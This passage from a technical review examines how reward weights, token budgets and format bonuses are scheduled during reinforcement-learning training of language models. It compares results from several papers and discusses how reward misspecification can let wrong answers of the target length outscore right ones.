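$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{c I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{c I_k}}, \qquad I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k,$$

where $c$ sets the speed of change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and agrees with the others. If the three weights start equal and the values of $cI_i$ are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, they become 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. In training, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

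Under GRPO, this rule matched the 83.6% average accuracy of fixed weights that favoured accuracy, with 650 tokens instead of 831. Under RLOO, it gave shorter responses than the best fixed setting (701 tokens against 824) but lower accuracy (82.0% against 83.0%). These figures average the best trade-offs found along each run, so they do not describe a single final model. Changing the weights gave little benefit on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shortening responses consistently reduced accuracy.

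### Feedback compared with a preset schedule

LEASH, LEAD and the gradient rule from Lu and colleagues test adaptation over time most directly, because all prompts share the same weights at a given step and the comparison runs hold those weights constant. LEAD's runs also set a separate target length for each problem, but so do its constant-weight runs. GRPO-λ and SmartThinker mainly test adaptation across prompts.

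Showing that feedback was necessary also takes a comparison with a preset schedule. Wei and colleagues made one by replacing LEAD's controller with a linear decay in the length weight from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 50 updates. Everything else matched, including the training seed:

| Step | Linear decay | LEAD's controller |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 54.0%, 3,640 tokens | 53.5%, 3,561 tokens |
| 450 | 52.3%, 3,637 tokens | 53.9%, 3,343 tokens |

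The preset schedule was slightly more accurate at step 300, but the controller was ahead by 1.6 points at step 450. With one seed per method, that 1.6-point gap could be chance. By step 450 the two length weights had been nearly equal for hundreds of steps (about 0.07 and 0.05), so it isn't clear what the controller was doing differently. For this model, the controller's main benefit may have been finding a suitable decay without a search.

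A developer can turn any controller into a preset schedule by averaging the penalty coefficient at each training step over a few pilot runs. If later runs with that schedule match the controller's accuracy and length, continuous feedback is useful only for finding the schedule.

Extending the LEASH run would test the final-weight hypothesis with little extra compute. The coefficient was close to zero by about step 450, yet responses remained near 2,000 tokens for the rest of the roughly 500-step run. The test would set the coefficient to exactly zero and continue training for several hundred steps. If length climbs back towards that of a model trained without a penalty, the short responses depended on keeping the penalty. If length and accuracy both hold, a temporary penalty has had a lasting effect.

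## Tightening a token budget during training

A developer can also keep the weight of a length reward constant and lower the target length during training, for example from 256 tokens to 87. This avoids part of the cancellation problem described earlier, because GRPO can cancel the weight but still preserves a change in which answer scores best. If every answer in a group is correct and the lengths range from 80 to 250 tokens, the longest answer has the highest advantage when the target is 256, and one of the shortest does when the target is 87.

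The argument for lowering the target gradually resembles the argument for a warmup. The model first learns to solve the problems at whatever length it needs, then to write the same solutions in fewer tokens.

### A budget that shrinks exponentially

Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, set the token budget at training step $t$ to

$$B(t) = \max\left(1,\ B_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/T \rfloor}\right),$$

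where $B_0$ is the initial budget, $\gamma$ is the decay factor and $T$ is the number of steps between changes. The brackets round down, so the budget falls in stages. Starting from 256 tokens with a factor of 0.7 and a change every 150 steps, a 600-step run has budgets of 256, 179, 125 and 87.

The prompt tells the model to use exactly the current number of tokens, and a length reward pays it for coming close. For a budget $L$ and a response of $\ell$ tokens, the reward is

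$$R_{\text{len}}(\ell)=R_{\max}\times\begin{cases}\ell/L & \text{if } \ell\le L,\\ 2-\ell/L & \text{if } L<\ell\le 2L,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>2L.\end{cases}$$

The length reward is a triangular function of response length that peaks at the budget. When the budget is 87 tokens, a response of 87 tokens earns the maximum, one of about 44 or 130 earns half, and one of 174 or more earns nothing. A response can therefore lose reward by being too short. The total reward is a weighted sum of correctness, length and format rewards, and the weights stay constant throughout training.

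Hammoud and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant 87-token budget, using Qwen-2.5-7B and groups of eight rollouts. SVAMP and GSM+ contain variations on school arithmetic problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Constant budget of 87 | Budget falling from 256 to 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 82.71%, 87.0 tokens | 86.20%, 88.8 tokens |
| GSM8K | SVAMP | 77.67% | 85.00% |
| GSM8K | GSM+ | 62.75% | 67.58% |
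| MATH500 | MATH500 | 38.80%, 179.3 tokens | 43.40%, 137.1 tokens |

Before training, the model scored 83.55% on GSM8K with 258.4 tokens, so the constant budget slightly reduced its accuracy and the falling budget raised it.

The GSM8K result is unusually useful evidence about timing because the two runs had the same final budget and finished at nearly the same length. Under the final-weight hypothesis, they should have been equally accurate. The gap was 3.5 points, or 46 of the 1,319 test problems, which is larger than the choice of test problems would usually produce by chance. It could still reflect chance differences between training runs, since only one score is reported for each arm.

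The MATH500 result is much weaker evidence, because both runs used the same 500 problems for training and testing. It shows that the falling budget helped the model fit its training problems, but that benefit may not carry over to new ones.

### What the constant budget was up against

The constant-budget run had the hardest target from its first step. The untrained model averaged 258 tokens on GSM8K, well above the 174 at which the length reward reaches zero. If all eight rollouts in a group are longer than that, they earn the same length reward, so that reward does not favor the shorter ones. The falling budget started at 256, almost equal to the model's average. After each cut, an answer at the old budget still earned $2 - 1/0.7 = 0.57$ of the maximum length reward, and a shorter answer earned more.

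The schedule may therefore have helped by giving the model a reward that rose as its answers got shorter, rather than by protecting exploration. The MATH500 results fit this explanation better. Under the exploration hypothesis, early pressure should make answers too short, but the constant-budget run averaged 179 tokens, more than twice its 87-token target and 42 more than the run with the schedule. To separate the two explanations, one could train with the same constant budget and a length reward that declines gradually out to about 500 tokens, so that the reward isn't flat at the model's initial answer lengths.

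The constant-budget run may also have needed more time. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the token limit by the number of tokens the starting model needs to reach its first correct solution. As this ratio approaches zero, informative rollouts become so rare that training requires vastly more data. Learning was most efficient at ratios between 1.5 and 2. If we use the average GSM8K response length to estimate the tokens needed, a limit of 87 gives a ratio of 0.34 and a limit of 256 gives 1.0. However, the theory concerns a hard limit, whereas the reward formula above still gives a correct answer its correctness reward at any length.

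*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports that with very tight limits of 128 and 256 tokens on mathematics problems, the average reward stayed near zero for tens to hundreds of passes through the data before rising steadily. Stopping a comparison after a fixed number of steps can therefore make a slow start look like permanent damage.

The choice of reward weights also has a substantial effect on accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues ran the falling budget with two settings. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.3 for length, GSM8K accuracy was 87.34% at 93.5 tokens. Swapping the weights gave 85.37% at 92.3 tokens. Both results beat the constant budget, but the two-point difference is more than half of the gain credited to the schedule. A constant budget with a heavier correctness weight might therefore close much of the gap with the falling budget.

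### When a wrong answer outscores a right one

Wrong answers also earn the length reward. Suppose the maximum rewards for correctness and length are both 1 before weighting, and every answer follows the format. With the length-heavy weights, a wrong answer of exactly the budgeted length earns 0.6. A right answer earns 0.3 plus 0.6 times its length score, so it earns less than that wrong answer when its length score is below one half. Its score is that low when it is shorter than half the budget or longer than one and a half times the budget.

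The range therefore moves as the budget falls. Here is how a right answer of 140 tokens fares:

| Budget | Lengths at which a right answer beats any wrong one | Reward for the 140-token right answer | Best reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 to 384 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 179 | 90 to 268 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 125 | 63 to 187 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 87 | 44 to 130 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first 450 steps, the right answer earns more reward than any wrong one. Under the final budget, it earns less than a wrong answer of 87 tokens, although the weights and the answer are the same. The schedule here delays the opportunity for reward farming but doesn't remove it. The model has little time to exploit it if the run stops soon after reaching the final budget.

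With the correctness-heavy weights, a wrong answer can't outscore a right one, because a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 from length and a right answer earns at least 0.6. More generally, the maximum weighted reward for correctness should exceed the maximum weighted reward for length. In groups with no right answers, however, the update still trains the model to write wrong answers of the requested length. Giving the length reward only to right answers would remove this incentive too.

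The GSM8K scores give no evidence that farming took over, since even the length-heavy run finished above the untrained model. Most of its answers were right, so wrong answers of the ideal length would have gained it little. The risk of farming is greater on problems the model rarely solves or cannot solve in 87 tokens.

Hammoud and colleagues also tried a length reward that stays at its maximum for every response up to the budget. Across five benchmarks, the average response fell from 135 tokens to 94, and accuracy fell from 57.9% to 55.0%. They conclude that the triangular reward preserves useful reasoning by encouraging the model to use its whole budget. But the response lengths differ so much that a triangular reward with a lower final budget might have lost just as much accuracy.

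### How large each cut should be

The size of the cuts matters even when the first and last budgets are the same. Hammoud and colleagues compared models trained on GSM8K with one, three and seven cuts over 600 steps. The last column averages the other four benchmarks.

| Cuts | Factor | Steps at each budget | MATH500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 300 | 9.8%, 336 tokens | 63.1%, 227 tokens |
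| 3 | 0.700 | 150 | 37.4%, 201 tokens | 63.1%, 119 tokens |
| 7 | 0.857 | 75 | 38.4%, 132 tokens | 62.7%, 111 tokens |

The paper describes the single cut as slow decay because it comes late, but it is also the most abrupt. That run trained at 87 tokens for 300 steps, longer than either of the others, yet gave the longest answers. The length reward formula may explain this. When the budget is multiplied by $\gamma$, an answer at the old budget keeps $2 - 1/\gamma$ of the maximum reward, which is positive only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Here $\gamma$ was 0.34, so a 256-token answer no longer earned any length reward, and neither did one trimmed to 200 tokens. On GSM8K, the run finished at 178 tokens, just too long to earn the reward.

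A developer using this triangular reward should therefore avoid halving the budget in one step. Among smaller cuts, size seems to make little difference to accuracy, since the runs with three and seven cuts averaged within half a point of each other. The single cut's entire loss of accuracy comes from MATH500, where it scored 9.8%. Short reasoning probably doesn't explain that score, because the answers were longer than in the other runs. A fault such as unfinished or unreadable answers may be responsible.

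The three-cut schedule removes 77 tokens, then 54, then 38. A linear version removes about 56 each time, giving budgets of roughly 256, 200, 143 and 87. Switching to the linear version raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 60.0%, while average length rose only from 135 to 140 tokens. On MATH500, accuracy rose by 5.4 points at almost the same length, but on GSM+ it fell by 1.2 points and answers grew by 33 tokens. The linear schedule allows more tokens in the middle of training, which may help on harder problems, but a single run of each is weak evidence for preferring either schedule.

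Both curves give every problem the same budget at a given step. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) proposes a scheduler that estimates difficulty during training and shifts tokens towards problems that are currently hard for the model. The reasoning is that as the model improves, easy problems need fewer tokens, while hard ones may need more.

### Lowering a hard limit in rounds

A budget can also be a cap on response tokens, in which case a wrong answer never earns any reward for its length. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models with GRPO on 2,470 competition problems and gave zero reward to any response that did not reach a right answer within the limit. They compared training directly at 2,000 tokens with training in three rounds at 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens.

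Each round starts from a checkpoint of the round before. Hou and colleagues chose it by testing on older AIME problems, taking the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than 10% of the original model's accuracy. A model that scored 30% at first could therefore fall to 27%, in any round. The results below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with up to 32,768 tokens allowed at test time:

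| Model | Before training | 2,000 directly | 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

The DeepScaleR row is the best evidence for successive limits, which gave 1.5 points more accuracy at almost the same length. The distilled model's main gain was shorter answers. For QwQ-32B, the successive rounds shortened answers a little further, but accuracy also fell slightly. Hou and colleagues found that this model's accuracy on AIME dropped sharply once its answers became shorter than a certain length, and tightening the limit gradually would not remove that threshold.

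Starting at 4,000 tokens probably helps because more rollouts finish. The distilled model averaged over 10,000 tokens at first, so a limit of 2,000 cuts off most attempts at hard problems and can leave whole groups without a learning signal. The average fell to 5,232 tokens after the first round and 4,062 after the second, so the last limit was much less severe than it would have been at the start.

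However, the model trained in rounds also had two extra rounds of training and two more chances to select a good checkpoint. There was no control trained for three rounds at 2,000 tokens with the same number of steps and the same selection rule, so the extra training might account for some or all of the improvement.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, applied a decaying budget to a different task, in which the model reasons about which token comes next in a mathematical text. They used the same triangular reward, with a budget that falls smoothly:

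$$B_t = \max\left(B_{\min},\ \left\lfloor B_0\,\gamma^{t/T}\right\rfloor\right).$$

Here $T$ is the length of the whole run. With an initial budget of 800 tokens and a factor of 0.2, the budget falls to 357 halfway through and 160 at the end. The two trained models finished at 186 and 188 tokens.

Removing the budget mechanism lowered average accuracy from 46.9% to 40.2% for one model and from 59.1% to 48.7% for the other. The ablation had no run with a constant budget of 160, so the gain may come from having a budget at all rather than from decaying it.

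When Tian and colleagues trained the shortened models further on mathematics problems, their answers grew longer again. The score of the model based on Qwen3-14B rose from 25.2% to 64.3%, compared with 54.2% for Qwen3-14B without the earlier stage, so compression had not stopped it from learning longer reasoning. The growth in length could be explained by the change of task, but it fits the final-weight view that a model's length follows the reward it is currently training on.

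### Keeping the limit fixed and changing the optimiser

Liu and colleagues make the strongest case that a shrinking budget is unnecessary. Their DLER recipe uses the same kind of limit as ThinkPrune but holds it at 4,000 tokens throughout training. They attribute the accuracy lost in earlier work to how GRPO processes the resulting rewards.

They tested part of that claim directly. With DeepSeek-R1-7B and the same limit, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under ordinary GRPO. When they divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length. The length penalty was the same in both runs.

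That did not restore all the lost accuracy, so they made two more changes. GRPO normally ignores further updates to a token once its probability has risen by more than about 20%, and they raised this limit to 28%. The old limit had blocked updates to tokens such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning. They also added the filter described earlier, which discards groups whose rollouts all score zero or all score one.

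DLER's filter introduces harder problems gradually. At first, it excludes from the update any problem that the model never solves within 4,000 tokens. As the model's answers become shorter, it begins to solve some of these problems occasionally, and they enter training. Easy problems drop out once all 16 rollouts are correct. DLER therefore changes the problems over training while the token limit stays fixed. A falling budget has a similar effect, but it adjusts the limit so that the model can still solve the problems already in the batch.

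DLER and ThinkPrune both trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model, which allows a rough comparison:

| | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, before training | 82.9%, 5,560 tokens | 29.4%, 15,484 tokens |
| ThinkPrune, 4,000 to 2,000 in rounds | 83.2%, 1,938 tokens | 27.1%, 5,631 tokens |
| DLER, before training | 84.3%, 5,500 tokens | 29.8%, 16,916 tokens |
| DLER, fixed at 4,000 | 87.0%, 1,652 tokens | 34.4%, 3,551 tokens |

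DLER's fixed limit gave shorter answers and higher accuracy than ThinkPrune's schedule on both benchmarks. DLER also trained on about 40,000 problems, compared with ThinkPrune's 2,470, so the improvement can't be attributed to the optimiser alone. The comparison shows that a tight limit can achieve good accuracy without a schedule, but not whether a schedule would help once the optimiser is sound.

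Liu and colleagues trained the finished DLER models for another 150 steps, with the limit cut to 2,000 tokens on problems the model usually solved. The smaller model's answers shrank from 2,466 tokens to 2,106, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 57.4%. The 7B model's answers shrank from 2,405 tokens to 2,167, and its accuracy barely changed (69.7% to 69.5%). Lowering the limit late in training on easy problems seems safe here, but a comparison run of 150 more steps at 4,000 tokens would show how much of the change came from the lower limit.

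Better optimisation did not prevent a loss of accuracy in every model. When Liu and colleagues applied the higher clipping threshold and a 6,000-token limit to an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attributed the drop to public training data that was too easy for such a capable model.

### Accuracy beyond the budget

A model that does well at its training budget may have lost the ability to use a larger one. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO under a constant cap of about 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 percentage points under the same cap, but scored 30.2 points lower than the original with about 64,000 tokens available. These figures are averages over three seeds. Every run in their main comparison showed the same reversal, across three model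 families.

The trained model averaged about 5,000 tokens even when it could use 64,000, while the original model used about 27,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues made the trained model continue by removing its final answer and adding the word "Wait", up to four times, but its AIME accuracy at the largest limit did not improve. The training had changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops.

Changes to the training objective mostly traded accuracy at one token limit for accuracy at another. With an 8,000-token training cap, ordinary GRPO gained 41.3 points at the cap and lost 22.3 at 64,000 tokens. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update still produced a loss of 19.1 points. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the loss to 8.6 points but also cut the gain to 23.2. The ablations did not include DLER's batch-wise normalisation or its filtering of prompts. That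 matters because the DLER models kept their accuracy in tests that allowed 32,000 tokens, although they also started from weaker models, which had less accuracy to lose.

This complicates the GSM8K comparison between a constant and a falling budget. We can't tell from accuracy at around 87 tokens which run would benefit more from 500 tokens. If a gradual schedule preserves longer reasoning, the difference should be clearest with a high token limit at test time.

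*Kimi K2.5* reports the same problem, which it calls length overfitting, and introduces Toggle to address it. Toggle alternates between budgeted and unrestricted phases, switching every $m$ training iterations. In a budgeted phase, a right answer earns its reward only if it fits the problem's token budget, except on problems where the model's average accuracy is below a threshold. In an unrestricted phase, every right answer within the full response cap earns its reward. Each problem's budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's right answers, measured once at the start, so it never tightens.

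The unrestricted phase can reward longer reasoning only on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, and only when its longer attempts are more often right. Suppose the model always solves a problem, its answers take 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the budget is 4,000. In a budgeted phase the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group's mean, as Kimi K2.5 does, gives advantages of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. In an unrestricted phase all four rewards are 1, so the advantages are zero. The correctness reward no longer shortens the answers, but it doesn't lengthen them again either.

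Toggle shortened the output of K2 Thinking, an earlier Kimi reasoning model, by 25–30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers on science and general-knowledge tests. The published comparison is with the model before this training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of alternating the phases. To show that alternating helps, the team would need to train a second model with the budget always on, match the two for final length, and test both at several token limits.

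## Winding down format and partial-credit bonuses

Developers usually keep a length penalty or token budget on until training ends because they want the finished model to be brief. Format and partial-credit bonuses are meant to help the model earn its first rewards, and ideally developers can remove them once the correctness reward is enough on its own. To do so, developers need a way to tell when the model has learned the format and a reason to think that lowering the bonus afterwards has any effect.

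### What a format reward teaches on its own

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only a format reward. A response earned 1 if its final answer was in the expected box and parsed as valid mathematics, even if the answer was wrong. A second run used only the correctness reward.

Accuracy rose equally fast in the format-only and correctness runs for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then barely improved through step 100. Its final average over three mathematics benchmarks was 51.6%, compared with 53.0% for correctness training and 36.6% for the untrained model.

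Their separate measurements on MATH500 help to explain the stall:

| Training | Correct format | Accuracy | Accuracy among correctly formatted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format reward only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correctness reward only | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

The last column divides accuracy by format compliance to give the accuracy among well-formatted responses, assuming the evaluation never counts a badly formatted answer as right. If so, the format reward mostly taught the model to put answers it could already work out in the place where the program looks for them. Correctness training did this too, but it also raised accuracy among well-formatted responses by seven points.

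Correctness training raised format compliance from 87.3% to 95.0% without a format bonus, because an answer outside the box earned no reward. If the verifier needs the format to read the answer, the correctness reward will keep reinforcing the format after the bonus is removed.

Other models gained less from format alone. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.7 points from format-only training and 20.0 from correctness training. A Mistral model gained 4.1 and 9.3 points, respectively. The 15-step figure therefore describes one model and setup, and a developer should measure format compliance rather than reuse that number.

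### What annealing can change after saturation

The bonus can remain active in many groups even when compliance is high. With 16 independent rollouts per group, 56% of groups will contain at least one violation at 95% compliance, and 15% will at 99%. In the other groups the bonus cancels, so its weight makes no difference.

The weight does matter when a group contains both a violation and a mixture of right and wrong answers. Suppose one of eight rollouts is right, six are wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted. With a correctness reward of 1, the GRPO advantages are:

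| Format bonus | Right answer | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.63 | −0.33 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

With the full bonus, a single formatting mistake stops the update from discouraging the six wrong answers and makes it encourage the right one less. Lowering the bonus to 0.1 restores nearly all of the correctness signal, and the update still discourages the badly formatted response more than the others. Lowering it further to zero gains very little.

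When a group has no right answers and its rewards differ only in the format bonus, GRPO cancels the bonus's weight by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A small retained bonus can therefore protect the format on hard problems as strongly as a large one.

### Four ways to weight format and correctness

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, ran the most detailed comparison of format schedules. They trained small language models to call software tools, using GRPO with four rollouts per prompt. The format reward was 1 if the response contained the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward gave partial credit:

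$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\,\frac{m}{m_{\max}} - 3,$$

where $m$ counts matching tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and $m_{\max}$ is the score for a perfect match. For one tool with two parameters, the maximum is 4. The tool name and the set of parameter names are worth 1 each, and so is each value. A call with one wrong value scores 3 out of 4, which gives a reward of 1.5.

They expected the format to be easier to learn than correct tool use, so two of their schedules emphasise it early. The two-stage schedule switches at step 30, by which time the format reward had usually risen substantially. The gradual schedule depends on $p$, the fraction of training completed:

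$$R_{\text{format}} \in [-2+p,\ 2-p], \qquad R_{\text{correct}} \in [-2-p,\ 2+p].$$

The other two settings are constant. The last column compares the width of the format range with the width of the correctness range.

| Setting | Format range | Correctness range | Format : correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 1 | −3 to 3 | 1:6 |
| Equal maximum | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 1:2 |
| Two-stage | 0 to 1, then 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1, then −3 to 3 | 1:2, then 1:12 |
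| Gradual | −2 to 2, narrowing to −1 to 1 | −2 to 2, widening to −3 to 3 | 1:1, falling to 1:3 |

According to the text, the gradual schedule returns the format reward to its original scale, but the formula ends with a range twice as wide as the original.

The next table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use:

| Model | Original | Equal maximum | Two-stage | Gradual |
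|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 39.47% | 38.85% | 45.71% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 51.76% | 50.66% | 53.81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 42.47% | 41.33% | 46.85% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that gradual changes in reward scale support learning and that abrupt ones may disrupt it. The gradual schedule beat the two-stage one on every model, by 3 to 7 points. Its advantage over the original constant weights is much less clear. It lost 0.5 points on one Qwen model and gained 0.8 on the other, and it gained 2.8 on the third model. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, retrained the original recipe on a 7-billion-parameter model and got 57.73%, where the first paper reported 58.38%. That 0.65-point gap gives a rough idea of the noise, and the two Qwen differences are about the same size.

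### Did the gradual change matter?

The two schedules differ in smoothness and in their starting and ending ratios of format to correctness reward. The ratio in the settings table matters because multiplying both rewards by the same number does not change GRPO's advantages. The two-stage run spends most of its training at 1:12, while the gradual run keeps the format range at least a third as large as the correctness range.

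The final ratio alone could explain the pattern. As it goes from 1:12 (two-stage) through 1:6 (original) and 1:3 (gradual) to 1:2 (equal maximum), scores on all three models rise and then fall (for Llama, 41.33%, 44.10%, 46.85% and 42.47%). A best ratio around 1:6 to 1:3 would produce this result even if timing made no difference. Four settings are too few to establish such a curve, but runs with the ratio held constant at 1:12 and 1:3 would test it directly. Testing smoothness would require an abrupt schedule with the same endpoints as the gradual one, jumping from 1:1 to 1:3 halfway through training.

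The gradual run also gave format more relative weight than the equal-maximum run for the first two-thirds of training, yet it finished with higher accuracy on every model. Emphasising format early therefore seems to have done little lasting harm in these runs.

On the 1.5B model, the large gap between the two schedules has little to do with writing correct tool calls:

| Test category, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | Equal maximum | Two-stage | Gradual |
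|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline calls, checked by structure | 77.96% | 78.56% | 77.96% | 78.31% |
| Offline calls, checked by running them | 76.98% | 75.50% | 76.23% | 75.73% |
| Live user queries | 60.73% | 45.45% | 44.51% | 58.91% |
| Irrelevance detection | 56.44% | 16.44% | 10.61% | 57.20% |

Irrelevance detection tests whether the model declines to call a tool when none fits. The two-stage model nearly always called one anyway. The live score probably fell for the same reason, since some of the live queries also have no fitting tool.

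Training did not explicitly target irrelevance detection, and scores on it varied widely across the experiments. The untrained 1.5B model scored 82.49%, while most of its other reward variants scored below 26%. One seed per schedule is weak evidence when so much of the overall difference comes from an unstable category. With Llama, by contrast, the gradual schedule improved the structure of offline calls from 65.54% to 83.00% and barely changed irrelevance detection.

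### A schedule that kept a harmful bonus active

Qian and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning before each tool call. The constant version gave the model a bonus of $\min(L/512,\ 1)$ for a thinking section of length $L$. Because this bonus saturated quickly, they made a second version whose target grew with training:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \min\!\left(\frac{L}{512\,(1+p)},\ 1\right).$$

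Thinking became steadily longer, but accuracy did not improve:

| Model | No length bonus | Constant target | Growing target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 33.23% | 28.51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 48.89% | 48.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 44.98% | 43.15% |

The growing target did worse than the constant one on every model, probably because the constant bonus saturated. Once nearly every response met the 512 target, that bonus stopped distinguishing between them, whereas the growing target kept favouring longer thinking and so prolonged the reward farming.

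The final target may also have been too long for the setup. He et al. list a response cap of 1,024 tokens for the same training recipe. If that cap applied here and $L$ counted tokens, a response that reached the final target would have had no room for the tool call.

### When correctness saturates before format

He et al. trained on the same tool-calling data with the same two reward functions, and found the opposite learning order. Correctness rose first and levelled off around steps 25–30. The format reward stayed near zero until then and rose afterwards. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, which could come from differences in implementation. A schedule designed for format-first learning would have lowered the format weight just as the model began to learn the format.

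This order is possible because the program that scores tool calls does not need the complete format. In the GDPO experiments described earlier, one run on this task never produced the required format but was about as accurate as the others. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the correctness reward alone enforces the boxed-answer format.

SAW, He and colleagues' weighting rule, avoids assuming an order. It computes each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation in the batch divided by its mean, and gives each reward a share of the weight in proportion:

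$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j/\mu_j}.$$

Rewards that can be negative are first shifted so that their minimum is about zero. For a format reward of 0 or 1 with compliance $c$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$. If the coefficient for correctness stays at 0.3, the format weight changes as follows:

| Format compliance | Coefficient for format | Format weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
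| 90% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The rule therefore anneals the bonus automatically but slowly. It also puts nearly all the weight on a reward that the model almost never earns, which is wasteful unless the model can learn to earn it.

The gains in tool use were small:

| Model and algorithm | Constant weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% |
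| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% |

These scores come from a newer version of BFCL, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. He and colleagues averaged four evaluation runs, which reduces noise from sampling answers but not from training. They suggest that the gains under GDPO were modest because both rewards had largely saturated by the end of training. SAW mainly helped the model learn the format sooner. On a summarisation task where neither reward saturated, SAW raised the judge's score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 under GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 under GDPO.

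On the tool-calling task, SAW shifts weight towards format after correctness levels off, whereas the gradual schedule shifts weight away from format throughout training. Both papers report improvements over constant weights. This suggests that the direction of the shift matters less than whether the model can still learn from the reward that gains weight.

### A temporary bonus for rare reasoning modes

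A bonus can also preserve variety until the model has learned when each kind of response is useful. *ARM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained models to choose among four kinds: a direct answer, a short chain of reasoning, code, and a long chain of reasoning. Within about 10 training steps of ordinary GRPO, the model was using long reasoning for almost everything.

Their method, Ada-GRPO, multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that is larger when its mode is rare in the group. If $F$ of the $G$ rollouts use that mode, their formula simplifies to

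$$\alpha(t) = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G}{F}-1\right)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the total number of training steps. In a group of eight, a mode that appears once has its reward multiplied by 8 at the start, 4.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. Wrong answers still score zero, so the model can't earn anything just by using an unusual mode.

The model can still earn more reward from a less accurate mode. Suppose long reasoning is right 90% of the time and appears in seven of eight rollouts, while a short chain is right 30% of the time and appears in one. Their average rewards at the start are 1.03 and 2.4, and the short chain stays ahead for the first 63% of training. The decay is meant to end this distortion. Without it, test accuracy fluctuated more during training, although Wu and colleagues show only curves for this comparison.

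The decay is more abrupt on problems that every rollout solves. GRPO's normalization cancels the size of the bonus on these problems, so its effect stays at almost full strength until the last few steps.

The table shows average accuracy and length over seven benchmarks, with one response per question:

| Model | GRPO | Ada-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 66.5%, 1,136 tokens | 64.4%, 756 tokens |
| 7B | 73.2%, 1,173 tokens | 72.0%, 766 tokens |
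| 14B | 77.0%, 1,304 tokens | 75.5%, 853 tokens |

The paper's reported accuracy drop of less than 1% is for majority votes over eight responses. With single responses, accuracy drops by 1.2 to 2.1 points, while token use falls by about a third. The 7B model could still reason at length, since it scored 74.5% when told to use long reasoning on every question.

Both methods end with the same reward, because the multiplier is 1 at the final step, but they produce very different models. This is good evidence that a temporary bonus can affect where training ends up. The exploration hypothesis predicts this, because the update can't reinforce short modes that ordinary GRPO has stopped sampling. However, the bonus disappears only as the run finishes. Several hundred more steps with the multiplier at 1 would show whether the variety lasts or the model drifts back to long reasoning.

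### Making partial credit stricter

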